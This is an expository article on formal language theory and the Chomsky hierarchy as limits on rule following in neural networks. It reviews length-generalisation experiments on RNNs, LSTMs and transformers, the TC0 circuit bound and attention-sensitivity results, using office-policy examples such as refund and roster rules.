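# Formal language complexity as a limit on reliable rule following in neural networks

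## Rules, formal languages and the machines that check them

Formal language theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies sets of strings and the rules that generate or test them. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave it its modern form in the 1950s while looking for the computational basis of human language, and it later helped lay the groundwork for compilers and programming languages. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, write that it also applies to music, birdsong, the structure of RNA and almost anything else that follows rules.

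Researchers also apply formal language theory to neural networks, the trained programs behind today's language models. A company that gives a language model a refund policy wants the model to apply it as reliably to a case file with four hundred entries as to one with four. Whether that happens depends partly on how much the policy requires a reader to remember while going through the file, and the theory specifies that amount exactly.

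### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of those symbols. A formal language is any finite or infinite set of such strings, whether or not the strings mean anything.

A customer's case file can be written as a string, such as ovor, using three symbols: v (a clerk verifies the customer's identity), r (a clerk pays a refund) and o (anything else). Formal language theory treats the rule "no refund before identity is verified" as the set of strings in which every r comes after at least one v.

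An automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it at the end. It recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and no others. The simplest kind, the finite automaton, has five parts: a finite set of states Q, the alphabet Σ, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ, which determines the next state from the current state and the symbol just read. The current state is the machine's only memory. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it.

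The refund rule needs three states: U (identity unverified), V (verified) and X (rule broken). The machine starts in U, and both U and V are accepting states.

```
                 v
start --> ( U ) -----> ( V )
            |
            | r
            |
          ( X )

U stays in U on o.
V stays in V on o, v and r.
X stays in X on o, v and r.
```

Here is the machine's path through two short case files:

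```
event          o    v    o    r    r
state     U    U    V    V    V    V     accept

event          o    r    o    v    r
state     U    U    X    X    X    X     reject
```

The two files contain the same five events in a different order. In the rejected file, a clerk eventually verifies the customer, but by then the machine is in X and no event leads out of it.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

There are rules that no finite automaton can check. The textbook example is the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose a machine with k states recognised this language. Given k + 1 runs of a's of different lengths, at least two, of lengths i and j, must leave the machine in the same state, because there are more runs than states. The machine must then either accept both aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ or reject both, although only aⁱbⁱ belongs to the language.

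Overcoming this limit takes more memory, and the Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the kind of memory needed to recognise them. Every machine in the hierarchy has a finite automaton as its controller. The example languages below come from *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind study that sorted trained networks by these levels.

| Level | Machine | Memory besides the controller's state | Example language |
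|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | None | Some 0s, then some 1s |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | Unbounded stack, with only the top item in reach | Palindromes |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | Tape bounded by the length of the input | Any string written twice in a row |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | Unbounded tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt |

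Each level contains the ones above it in the table. The last level also includes the set of strings that describe machines that halt. A Turing machine can run the described machine and accept once it halts, but if the run continues, there is no general point at which it can safely reject.

A finite automaton can also use counters as memory. The languages it can recognise with one or more counters, taking one step per symbol, are called counter languages. One counter is enough for aⁿbⁿ. Two are enough for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is context-sensitive but not context-free, so an automaton with a single stack cannot recognise it. Counters cannot recognise palindromes, although these form a context-free language. Over a two-letter alphabet, there are 2ⁿ possible first halves of length n, and a fixed set of counters cannot take that many different values in n steps when n is large. The counter languages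 therefore include all the regular languages and fall within the context-sensitive ones, but they include only some of the context-free languages and some languages that are not context-free.

### Six office rules

Most rules in an office manual are low in the hierarchy, though at different levels. Each rule below applies to an event log of any length.

| Rule | What the checker stores | Memory |
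|---|---|---|
| No refund before identity is verified | A flag that changes once | Finite state: write once |
| The latest approval setting governs | The current setting | Finite state: overwrite |
| Every third refund is audited | The number of refunds, modulo 3 | Finite state: update from its own value |
| Five staff swap duties repeatedly | Who holds which duty now | Finite state: rearrange |
| Nested authorisations close in reverse order | Every open authorisation, in order | Stack |
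| A report repeats a submitted list exactly | The whole list | Tape |

The refund, approval, audit and roster rules are all regular, because a fixed number of states covers logs of every length. The refund rule takes three states, as above. The approval rule takes four: no setting yet, manual approval, automatic approval, and a broken state entered when a clerk handles a payment under the wrong setting. The audit rule takes three, one for each remainder when the number of refunds is divided by 3. The roster rule takes 120, since five people can hold five duties in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 ways. Its language consists of the logs that return everyone to their starting duty, and the machine accepts only those.

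How hard the audit rule is to check depends on what the log records. The rule has the difficulty shown in the table only if the log lists refunds without marking which were audited, so that the checker has to work out whether an audit is due. If the log also marks the audits, the checker only has to confirm that exactly two unaudited refunds precede each audited one. It can restart its count after every audit, which makes the rule no harder in kind than the approval rule.

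Authorisations nest when a clerk opens one inside another. If they are all of one type, the checker only has to count the open ones. With two types, it must also track which one to close next. This requires a stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently added item first. If two types nest at most three levels deep, the stack has only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible contents, so a finite automaton with 15 states and a reject state is enough.

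A stack returns the submitted list in reverse order, so the checker can use it to compare the list with its mirror image but not with a copy. To check the report, it needs a tape on which it can reach every entry.

### Four kinds of finite-state update

The refund flag and the duty roster are quite different rules, but both are regular. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) splits the regular languages into four nested levels by how events update the state. Each level has a counterpart in ordinary code.

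The refund rule is a *write once* rule, because a verified customer stays verified. Once the machine that checks the rule leaves a state, no sequence of events leads back to it. Algebraists call such a system R-trivial.

The approval rule allows *overwriting*, as when a program sets `x = 4` and later `x = 2`. Its core is the flip-flop, a one-slot memory that holds the most recently written value. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) turns the flip-flop into a formal language. Each string alternates instructions with bits: w writes the bit that follows, i marks a bit to ignore, and the bit after r must equal the last one written. So "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0" is legal and "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is not. In algebra, this level is called aperiodic, which means that once any update has been repeated enough times, further repeats change nothing. For example,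 setting approval to manual twice has the same effect as setting it once.

That stops being true when the new value depends on the old one, as in `x = x + 5` on a counter that wraps around. The smallest example is parity, the rule that a string contains an even number of 1s. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare it to a light switch that every 1 flips. The audit rule works the same way, but with three positions. Each refund moves the count to the next position, and the third position leads back to the first, so missing one refund makes every later answer wrong. Systems that can be decomposed into flip-flops and these wrap-around counters are called soluble.

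The top level is *rearrangement*, the swapping of `x` and `y`. The standard hard case is the S5 word problem, which is to find the order that results from a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Merrill and colleagues illustrate it with five balls that repeatedly change places, and the question of where ball 5 ends up. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that a log made up only of two-way swaps can still produce every rearrangement. Five is the smallest number of objects whose rearrangements don't break down into layers of wrap-around counters. Complexity theorists believe that solving the problem takes a longer chain of sequential computation than the soluble level does. Merrill and colleagues find the same problem in tracking chess pieces, program variables and possessions in a story.

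This top level, "general finite", contains every regular language. The scheme is based on Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's 1965 theorem that a cascade of simple parts can simulate any finite-state machine. How each part updates depends on the states of the parts before it. The parts are flip-flops, counters that wrap around at a prime number, and certain groups of rearrangements that cannot be broken down further.

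### Checking a string and producing one

Recognizing a language means accepting or rejecting each string, as a clerk does when checking a report. Writing the report means mapping one string to another, which is called transduction. A finite transducer is a finite automaton that can also emit a symbol at each transition. Transductions can be classified by the kind of memory they need, but this depends on the mapping, not just on the input and output languages. For example, reversing a string requires a stack, even though the possible inputs and the possible outputs are both the set of all strings over the alphabet, which is a regular language.

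Delétang and colleagues tested networks on transduction because training a classifier requires examples of illegal strings, and no general method yields a finite set of them that is sufficient. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies recognisers, so experiments on transduction bear on a parallel, less well understood hierarchy of functions. They trained yes-or-no classifiers on 18 languages and made many of their illegal strings by applying a few random edits to legal ones.

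The objection is correct as a matter of definition, but the choice does affect results. One task is to track moves around a ring of five positions. In Delétang and colleagues' version, recurrent networks had to output the final position, and they got it fully right. In Butoi and colleagues' version, the string already includes a final position, and the network has to judge whether it is correct. The best runs reached only 93% accuracy, and the errors were on strings with the right format but the wrong last digit.

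### How three kinds of network read a sequence

A simple recurrent network, or RNN, works much like an automaton. It reads one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step with the same formula: hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b). Here xₜ is the new symbol in numerical form, hₜ₋₁ is the old hidden state, and training sets the weights W, U and b. With infinitely precise numbers, the network could simulate any Turing machine, but real computers don't have such numbers, as *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) notes. With a fixed number of bits, the hidden state can take only finitely many values, so the simple RNN is a finite-state machine. It can still have a great many states, so in principle it could handle the 120 states of the duty roster.

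The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is an RNN with an added memory cell: cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ. The term gₜ is the proposed new content. The gate fₜ sets how much old content stays, and iₜ sets how much new content enters. Both gates are numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the new symbol and the old hidden state. When both stay near 1 and gₜ is +1 or −1, the cell counts up and down. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, found that trained LSTMs use particular cells to count, and they class the LSTM as a form of counter machine, more powerful than the simple RNN. Hardware eventually limits the count, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number can count by ones to more than 16 million before rounding interferes. The LSTM is also easier to train on long sequences. *Formal Aspects of Language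 Modeling* (2023) mentions that it better resists vanishing gradients, the fading of the training signal as it travels back through many steps.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes all positions in parallel through a fixed stack of layers and carries no hidden state from one symbol to the next. Each layer uses an operation called attention, in which every position i computes a query vector qᵢ and compares it with a key vector kⱼ from each position j that it may draw on. In a language model, those are the position itself and the earlier ones. The layer turns the scores qᵢ · kⱼ into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the value vectors vⱼ from those positions. Averaging by itself ignores order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, a signal for where each symbol stands in the sequence. Attention suits the approval rule well,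 since one attention operation can look up the latest setting however far back it is. It suits the duty roster less well, because a longer log has more swaps to work through while the number of layers stays the same.

### Why short examples do not settle the rule

Whether a network follows a rule depends on more than its architecture. *Expressivity* is what the network could compute with some setting of its weights. *Learnability* is what training actually finds from finite data. *Length generalization* is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. A network can be able to express a rule without learning to follow it reliably. Liu and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can represent the flip-flop, yet the transformers they trained kept making scattered errors when the mix of instructions changed.

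Experiments can only partly separate what a network can express from what it tends to learn. Butoi and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. In one set of runs, they also used strings of up to 40 symbols to decide when to stop training, so nothing in the procedure favoured one way of generalising to longer strings over another. The results therefore reflect the network's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others. In another set, they used strings of up to 80 symbols for that decision and reported the best of 40 networks, which comes closer to measuring expressivity, although a failure still does not prove that no suitable weights exist.

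The network's leaning matters because the training data can fit more than one rule. Suppose every training log has at most five refunds. "Audit every third refund" and "audit the third refund only" give the same result on all of these logs and first differ at the sixth refund. A perfect score on the training logs, or on new logs with at most five refunds, cannot show which rule the network has learned.

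In 1967, E. M. Gold considered a learner that goes through all candidate rules in a fixed order and returns the first that fits the data. He showed that it settles permanently on the right rule once the data include every string up to some sufficient length, with correct labels. His theorem does not give that length, but *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) does for finite automata. If the true machine has n states and the learner always chooses the machine with the fewest states that fits the data, all correctly labeled strings up to length 2n − 2 are enough.

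For the audit rule, the sufficient length is four events, even though the two audit policies agree up to five refunds. Four are enough because this learner prefers the rule with fewer states, and "every third" takes three states while "the third only" takes five. Ordinary training, which adjusts weights little by little to reduce error, may not have the same preference. The learner's guarantee also requires every possible log up to the sufficient length. For the duty roster, that length is 238 swaps, and with ten possible swaps at each step there are more than 10²³⁸ such logs. For context-free grammars as a class, Chen and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives a sufficient length from the size of a grammar.

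Real case files are limited in length, and any finite set of strings is regular, because an automaton can hold a separate path for each one. Fitch and Friederici give the Manhattan phone book as an example of a list that a finite automaton could store but a person could not. Delétang and colleagues concede that their maximum test length of 500 makes all their languages finite. Treating length as unbounded is an idealisation used to distinguish a rule from a stored list. With three kinds of event, there are about 12 quintillion possible case files of exactly forty events, and the three-state machine for the refund rule can check all of them, as well as any longer file. A network that relies on stored cases, or on a shortcut that works only at training lengths, will make mistakes somewhere beyond those lengths. One that has learned the rule should stay accurate, although Delétang and colleagues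 saw accuracy fall slightly with length even on some tasks they counted as solved. They attributed this to small numerical errors that accumulate from step to step.

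## The 2022 experiments that sorted networks by the Chomsky hierarchy

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks to find out which architectures learn rules that still work on longer inputs. The training strings had 1 to 40 symbols, and the test strings had 41 to 500. For most architectures, the kind of memory largely predicted which tasks they could still do on the longer strings. Transformers were the exception, failing on some of the simplest tasks but solving one from the highest level tested.

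### Tasks, networks and scores

Four of the tasks are regular, four are context-free and seven are context-sensitive. In Parity Check, a regular task, the network must read a string of a's and b's and answer whether the number of b's is even, as it is in aaabba. This requires only two states. In Reverse String, a context-free task, the network must turn aabba into abbaa, which requires a stack. In Duplicate String, a context-sensitive task, it must turn abaab into abaababaab, which requires a tape.

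The researchers compared the RNN, the LSTM and the transformer with two RNNs that had extra memory. The Stack-RNN can push values onto a stack and pop them off, and the Tape-RNN can write to a tape and move along it. Each network received the input followed by one blank for every symbol of the answer. It filled in the blanks in a single pass, without taking its earlier outputs as input. Training used a million batches of 128 freshly generated strings, enough for nearly the best possible performance at the training lengths.

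The score is the percentage of answer symbols that a network gets right, averaged over the test lengths. Delétang and colleagues reported the best score across ten random starting points (seeds) and three learning rates. For the transformer, they also chose the best of five positional encoding options, including none at all. They counted a task as solved if the score reached 90%.

| Task | Level | Guessing | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
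|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | Regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity Check | Regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Even Pairs amounts to checking whether a string's first and last symbols match. In Bucket Sort, the network has to put a string of digits in ascending order, and each digit has only five possible values.

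### Where the hierarchy fits and where it does not

The plain RNN solved all four regular tasks and nothing else. With a stack, it also solved three of the four context-free tasks. With a tape instead, it solved the same three plus four of the seven context-sensitive tasks. The RNN and the LSTM scored around 60% on Reverse String, but this need not mean partial success. The longest training length was 40, and a network that got the 40 most recent symbols right and guessed the rest would score about 61%.

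Even networks with the right kind of memory failed some tasks. In Solve Equation, the network must find the unknown in an equation with brackets. The equation's result comes only at the end of the string, so the network has to keep track of the results for every possible value of the unknown. Binary multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length, but these networks take a fixed number of steps per symbol. A task's level in the hierarchy specifies the kind of memory it needs, but not how long the computation takes or how hard it is to learn.

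The LSTM solved the regular tasks and Bucket Sort. This fits its ability to count, since five counters are enough to sort five kinds of digit.

The transformer solved only Even Pairs, from the lowest level tested, and Bucket Sort, from the highest. Even Pairs requires looking at just two places in the string, and Bucket Sort requires only counting how many times each symbol appears. Delétang and colleagues note that transformers did best on tasks where the order of the symbols makes no difference. Order makes no difference in Parity Check either, yet the transformer did barely better than guessing on it, even though Parity Check needs only two states and Bucket Sort needs five unbounded counters. The level of an office rule is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer to follow.

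### Inside the trained networks

A network can score highly by closely approximating the rule, so the researchers also examined what some of the networks were computing. When they plotted the hidden states of an RNN trained on Parity Check, the states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the running answer and the last symbol read. These four states form a finite automaton, although two would have been enough for the task.

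The Stack-RNN did not use its stack on Parity Check, which doesn't require one. On Reverse String, it pushed symbols until the first blank and then popped them until the stack was empty. On arithmetic with brackets, it pushed the running result at each opening bracket and retrieved it at the closing one. These are the textbook algorithms for the tasks. The Tape-RNN was harder to interpret, but on a short Duplicate String example it wrote the input to the tape, returned to the start and read out the copies.

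This kind of evidence is the best reason to expect these networks to handle strings longer than 500 symbols too. Delétang and colleagues do not claim this, because they did not extract the full automata from the networks.

The network also needs long enough training strings. On Reverse String, the Stack-RNN failed to generalise when its training strings had fewer than 10 symbols. The researchers suspect that it stored a lookup table instead of learning to reverse. That would be feasible, since a two-letter alphabet allows only 1,022 strings of one to nine symbols.

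On Cycle Navigation, the task of tracking moves around a ring of five positions, the transformer scored 61.9%, where guessing would give 20%. Its attention patterns indicated that it was measuring how common each kind of move was and working out the final position from that. But attention weights add up to 1, so this method yields each move's share of the string instead of its count. One extra step forward changes the share of forward moves by 5 percentage points in a string of 20 moves, but by only 0.2 points in a string of 500. The method is sound in principle, but it needs finer precision as strings get longer. The network's internal representations of the five possible answers formed clear clusters for short strings and merged as the strings grew.

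### Unfamiliar positions as a cause of failure

Delétang and colleagues suggested another cause of the transformer's failures in general. A transformer trained on strings of up to 40 symbols has never encountered the encoding for position 150. They found that first-layer activity on Reverse String looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. The recurrent networks don't have this problem because they don't need position encodings.

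In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation by removing the unfamiliar positions. During training, they drew position numbers at random from 1 to 2,048 and put them in ascending order, with a new draw for each batch. A string of five symbols might get the positions 12, 340, 341, 977 and 1,803 instead of 1 to 5. The network could therefore learn to use the order of the positions from strings of at most 40 symbols. At test time, a string of 500 symbols received 500 ordered positions from the same range.

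"Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers" reported results from 6,000 models trained on the same 15 tasks, with the best scores rising by 12 percentage points on average. Reverse String rose from 62.3% to 95.1%, and Missing Duplicate, where the network has to restore a hidden symbol in a string written twice, rose from 56.5% to 100%. Duplicate String rose from 52.8% to 75.1%, still short of the 90% bar. Users of the method have to know roughly how long the longest input will be so that they can choose a large enough range of positions.

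Unfamiliar positions caused failures on some tasks, but they can't explain the failure on Parity Check, where the best score stayed below 53%. A transformer without positional encoding never receives an unfamiliar position, but it still scored only 51.9%. Ruoss and colleagues present their method as a remedy for one of several causes. Another cause they mention is that attention becomes less sharply focused as strings get longer.

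The repaired transformer's results fit the hierarchy no better than the original's. It solved Reverse String, which needs a stack, and Missing Duplicate, which is context-sensitive, but it still failed on a rule that needs only two states.

### How much depends on the test design

In an additional experiment, Delétang and colleagues had the networks produce the answer one symbol at a time and read each symbol back before producing the next. The transformer, which had failed Duplicate String with a best score of 52.8%, now reached 100%. The researchers suggest that this worked because each answer symbol stays at a fixed distance from the one it copies. In Reverse String, that distance grows by two with every symbol, and the transformer's score fell to 53.5%. Scores for the recurrent networks hardly changed. Even in this version, the transformer wrote only the answer and could not write out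 intermediate steps, which most current language models can do at length.

The networks were also tiny. The transformer had five layers, represented each position with 64 numbers, and learned each task from scratch. A modern language model is far larger and has already learned from an enormous amount of text. The scores are evidence about an architecture under one training method, and they don't predict how often a particular language model will misapply a rule. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that suitable weights might exist even where their training didn't find them.

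The experiments tested whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all, so reporting the best seed makes sense. Someone who has to rely on a single trained network also needs to know how often training succeeds. On Missing Duplicate, the Tape-RNN's best score was 100%, but its average over the seeds was 66.1%. The transformer's best score on Bucket Sort was 91.9%, but its average was 35.7%.

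Other researchers have kept much of this design since Delétang and colleagues presented the study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023. *DeltaProduct* (2025), which introduces a newer kind of recurrent network, likewise trains on strings of up to 40 symbols. It tests on strings of up to 256 and reports the best of three runs.

Good performance at the training lengths does not guarantee good performance on longer strings, which makes it harder to pick the good runs. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) retrained LSTMs and transformers on the 2022 benchmark and chose among the results using strings of 31 to 40 symbols. Nineteen LSTM runs and 19 transformer runs learned to handle the training lengths. Of these, 12 LSTM runs and no transformer runs also handled longer strings. The transformers used either rotary positional encoding, a common type, or no positional encoding,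 and did not use the randomised positions.

The 90% threshold is low for a rule that should always hold. In a task with a one-symbol answer, such as Parity Check, a network could pass while getting one string in ten wrong. In tasks with longer answers, the score is the share of correct symbols, which makes the threshold even easier to meet. At the transformer's 91.9% on Bucket Sort, a 250-symbol answer would contain about 20 wrong symbols. Even a network that got 99% of symbols right, with independent errors, would get an entire answer of that length right only about 8% of the time. Averaging over all test lengths can also hide a steady decline in accuracy, with few errors at 50 symbols and many at 500.

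### A retest with yes-or-no answers

Butoi and colleagues released their 18 languages as a benchmark called FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition). Their networks had to accept or reject strings instead of producing answers, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The ranking of the architectures can still be compared, and it changed on several tasks. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over repeated runs.

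| Task | Study | RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | Delétang and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 67.7 |
| Even Pairs | Butoi and colleagues | 60 | 83 | 99 |
| Parity | Delétang and colleagues | 95.5 | 100 | 50.4 |
| Parity | Butoi and colleagues | 71 | 90 | 56 |
| Bucket Sort | Delétang and colleagues | 22.5 | 79.4 | 35.7 |
| Bucket Sort | Butoi and colleagues | 84 | 69 | 63 |

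On Even Pairs, the order reversed. The RNN's average of 60% is about what two perfect runs and eight runs of guessing would give, so the RNN can express the rule but seldom learns it. The amount of data may have played a part, since Butoi and colleagues used a fixed set of 10,000 strings for each language, whereas the 2022 networks saw new strings throughout training. On Bucket Sort, the RNN moved from last place to first. Butoi and colleagues think their RNNs may have done better overall because they had several layers, a different activation function and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

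The result for parity held up. The best of the 40 transformers validated on longer strings reached only 60%, while the best RNN and the best LSTM were perfect. The transformer also had trouble with other regular languages. Its best score was 86% on the language of strings that repeat 01 any number of times, and 82% on the authorisation rule with two types and at most three levels of nesting, written with brackets. The LSTM reached 98% on the bracket language and the RNN nearly 100%. Butoi and colleagues point out that an earlier mathematical construction shows how a transformer can recognise such languages, so the difficulty here lies in learning them.

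The transformer, however, came close to perfect on Majority, the language of strings with more 1s than 0s, which no finite automaton can recognise. Butoi and colleagues relate this pattern to *sensitivity*, which measures how readily changing one symbol changes whether a string belongs to the language. In parity, changing any symbol has this effect. In Even Pairs, only the first and last symbols matter, and in Majority a single change matters only when the counts are nearly equal. The transformer's results on these languages match the languages' sensitivity better than their level in the hierarchy.

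Scores in the 80s on this test are less impressive than they sound. Half of the test strings were legal, and the researchers generated about half of the illegal ones at random. For many languages, random strings are obviously wrong, so a network could score about 75% by accepting every legal string and rejecting only the random ones. Butoi and colleagues examined two languages on which the transformer struggled and found that it had the most trouble with illegal strings one or two edits away from a legal one. A company that uses a network to check its case files would have the same problem, since a file with one refund out of place looks almost exactly like a correct one.

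### The claim about scaling

A model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its size, training data and computing power increase, a pattern described by scaling laws. In the 2022 study, Delétang and colleagues argued that if an architecture is confined to one level of the hierarchy, no amount of scaling will lift it to the next. To test this, they trained transformers with 5 to 25 layers for 100,000 to 10 million steps. More layers or longer training generally did not improve scores on longer strings, and they concluded that the hierarchy implies "a hard limit on scaling laws" in their setup.

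The experiment shows that more layers and more data of the same kind were not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the limit lies in the architecture. On Even Pairs, the five-layer transformers scored between 90% and 97.5%, while those with 20 and 25 layers scored 50.1%, which is no better than guessing. A deeper transformer should be able to do nearly everything a shallower one can if its extra layers do almost nothing, so the drop looks like a failure of training. All the transformers also used ordinary relative positions, which encode the distance between symbols, and longer strings contain distances not seen in training. A year later, Ruoss and colleagues raised the score on Reverse String above 90% with a five-layer transformer just by changing how positions were encoded. Butoi and colleagues also found little benefit from size, but their largest networks had only about 128,000 adjustable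 weights.

The claim also does not carry over to current language models that write out their work. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on 115 tasks, from regular languages to recursively enumerable ones. The models received the rules in ordinary language and had to write out the steps of the abstract machine as well as the final answer. Performance fell as the level rose, so the hierarchy still helped to predict difficulty. But results kept improving as the models used more computation on each problem, and the researchers found no hard ceiling. They attribute the present limits to inefficiency, because practical reliability would take a prohibitive amount of computation, while an ordinary program does the same work with far less.

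The 2022 finding about parity has held up better than the general claim about scaling. In separate studies, Delétang, Ruoss, Butoi and their colleagues trained transformers to answer in a single pass, using different positional encodings, sizes and training objectives. The highest parity score any of them reported for a transformer on the longer test strings was 63%, where guessing gives about 50%.

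## What fixed-depth attention can and cannot compute

A recurrent network reads a 500-symbol string in 500 successive updates. A transformer that answers in one pass processes the string in sequential rounds, one per layer. The five-layer transformers in the 2022 experiments therefore ran five rounds whether the string had 40 symbols or 500. A longer string adds parallel work within each round but no more rounds. LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers, so it runs 32 rounds on a case file of any length unless it writes out intermediate steps.

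Transformers train quickly on modern chips because they work in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, suggest that this much parallelism limits what any architecture can compute. They describe the transformer's limit in terms of circuits, which complexity theorists use to measure how much of a computation can happen at the same time.

### Three classes of circuit

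A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates that takes bits as input. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each circuit takes inputs of a single length, so recognising a language requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. In the three classes below, the size can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

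| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs per gate | Constant |
| TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates, which test whether at least k (or at most k) of their inputs are 1 | Constant |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs per gate | Proportional to log n |

Parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s, separates the first two classes. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute it, but circuits with threshold gates can. For example, a four-bit string has an odd number of 1s if it has exactly one or exactly three. To check for exactly three, one threshold gate tests for at least three, another tests for at most three, and an AND gate combines the results. An OR gate then combines the two cases. Longer strings need more gates but still only three levels.

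NC1 circuits can compute parity by finding the parity of each pair of bits, then of each group of four, and so on. The same method works for the duty roster. If Ana and Ben swap duties and then Ben and Carla swap, Ana ends up with Ben's old duty, Ben with Carla's and Carla with Ana's. A circuit can store this result as a single rearrangement and combine it with the rearrangement from the next pair of swaps.

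```
swaps      s1   s2   s3   s4   s5   s6   s7   s8
round 1     s1-s2     s3-s4     s5-s6     s7-s8
round 2          s1-s4               s5-s8
round 3                    s1-s8
```

Doubling the number of swaps adds one round, so 500 swaps take 9 rounds and a million take 20. There is no obvious way to do this with threshold gates in a constant number of rounds, because counting how often each pair swapped is not enough to determine who ends up with which duty. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

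### The TC0 bound

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers reading n tokens can compute only functions in TC0 if each number inside them has at most on the order of log n bits. That many bits are enough to number every position in the input. GPT-3, for example, could read 2,048 tokens, which takes 11 bits to number. Networks usually store numbers in 16 or 32 bits. The result makes sense because each layer multiplies, compares and averages numbers, and threshold circuits can do that arithmetic in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also needs only constant depth.

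The circuits also form a *uniform* family, meaning that one program, using very little memory, can generate the circuit for any input length. Without this condition, a circuit family could have the answers to uncomputable problems wired into it. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what is practical, so adding bits to each number is unlikely to overcome it.

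Barrington proved in 1986 that the S5 word problem, the mathematical form of the duty roster, is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a TC0 solution to it would give a TC0 solution to every problem in NC1. The same is true of Boolean formula evaluation, which means working out whether an expression such as "true AND NOT (false OR true)" is true. Office policies contain such expressions whenever exceptions have their own exceptions. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with fixed depth and log precision can solve either problem correctly at every input length in one pass.

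This argument against transformers would fail if the classes turned out to be equal. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, describe the two problems as *believed* to be outside TC0, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also treats the difference between the classes as an assumption.

The bound applies to sufficiently long inputs but doesn't specify how long they must be, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might solve such problems easily when n is small. The pairwise method needs only 20 rounds for a million swaps. If a transformer could do each round in one layer, 32 layers would be more than enough for any roster log an office is likely to produce. The bound also no longer applies once a model can read back what it has written.

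Merrill and Sabharwal also studied transformers that receive a rule as part of their input. They constructed one that can perfectly carry out any instructions written as a TC0 circuit. But under a different unproved assumption, that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, no such transformer can always decide whether a string obeys an arbitrary context-free grammar supplied with it.

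### How much one symbol counts

The failures on parity come from averaging, as did the 2022 transformer's difficulty tracking moves around a ring. Circuit classes do not explain the parity failures, since parity is in TC0. When attention is equal across all symbols, changing one bit moves the average by 1/n, which is 0.025 at length 40 and 0.002 at length 500, but it always reverses the correct answer. At length 500, the later parts of the network would have to output "even" for an average of 0.500, "odd" for 0.502 and "even" again for 0.504.

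Concentrating attention on fewer symbols has limited benefit when attention scores stay within fixed limits, because the maximum weight one symbol can receive falls as the input gets longer. Hahn (2019) calculated this maximum in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. If all scores are between −3 and 3, for example, one symbol can get at most 91% of the weight at length 40, 45% at length 500 and 1% at length 40,000.

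From this, Hahn proved that changing one symbol (other than the last) changes the network's final internal representation by at most a constant divided by n. The proof assumes that the number of layers and the size of the weights stay fixed as inputs get longer, and that the functions applied at each position are smooth, so a small change in input cannot produce a disproportionately large change in output. Under these conditions, the network's predictions for odd and even strings get closer as the strings get longer, and its confidence on parity falls towards chance. In a recurrent network, by contrast, one changed bit can flip the hidden state, and the effect lasts to the end of the string.

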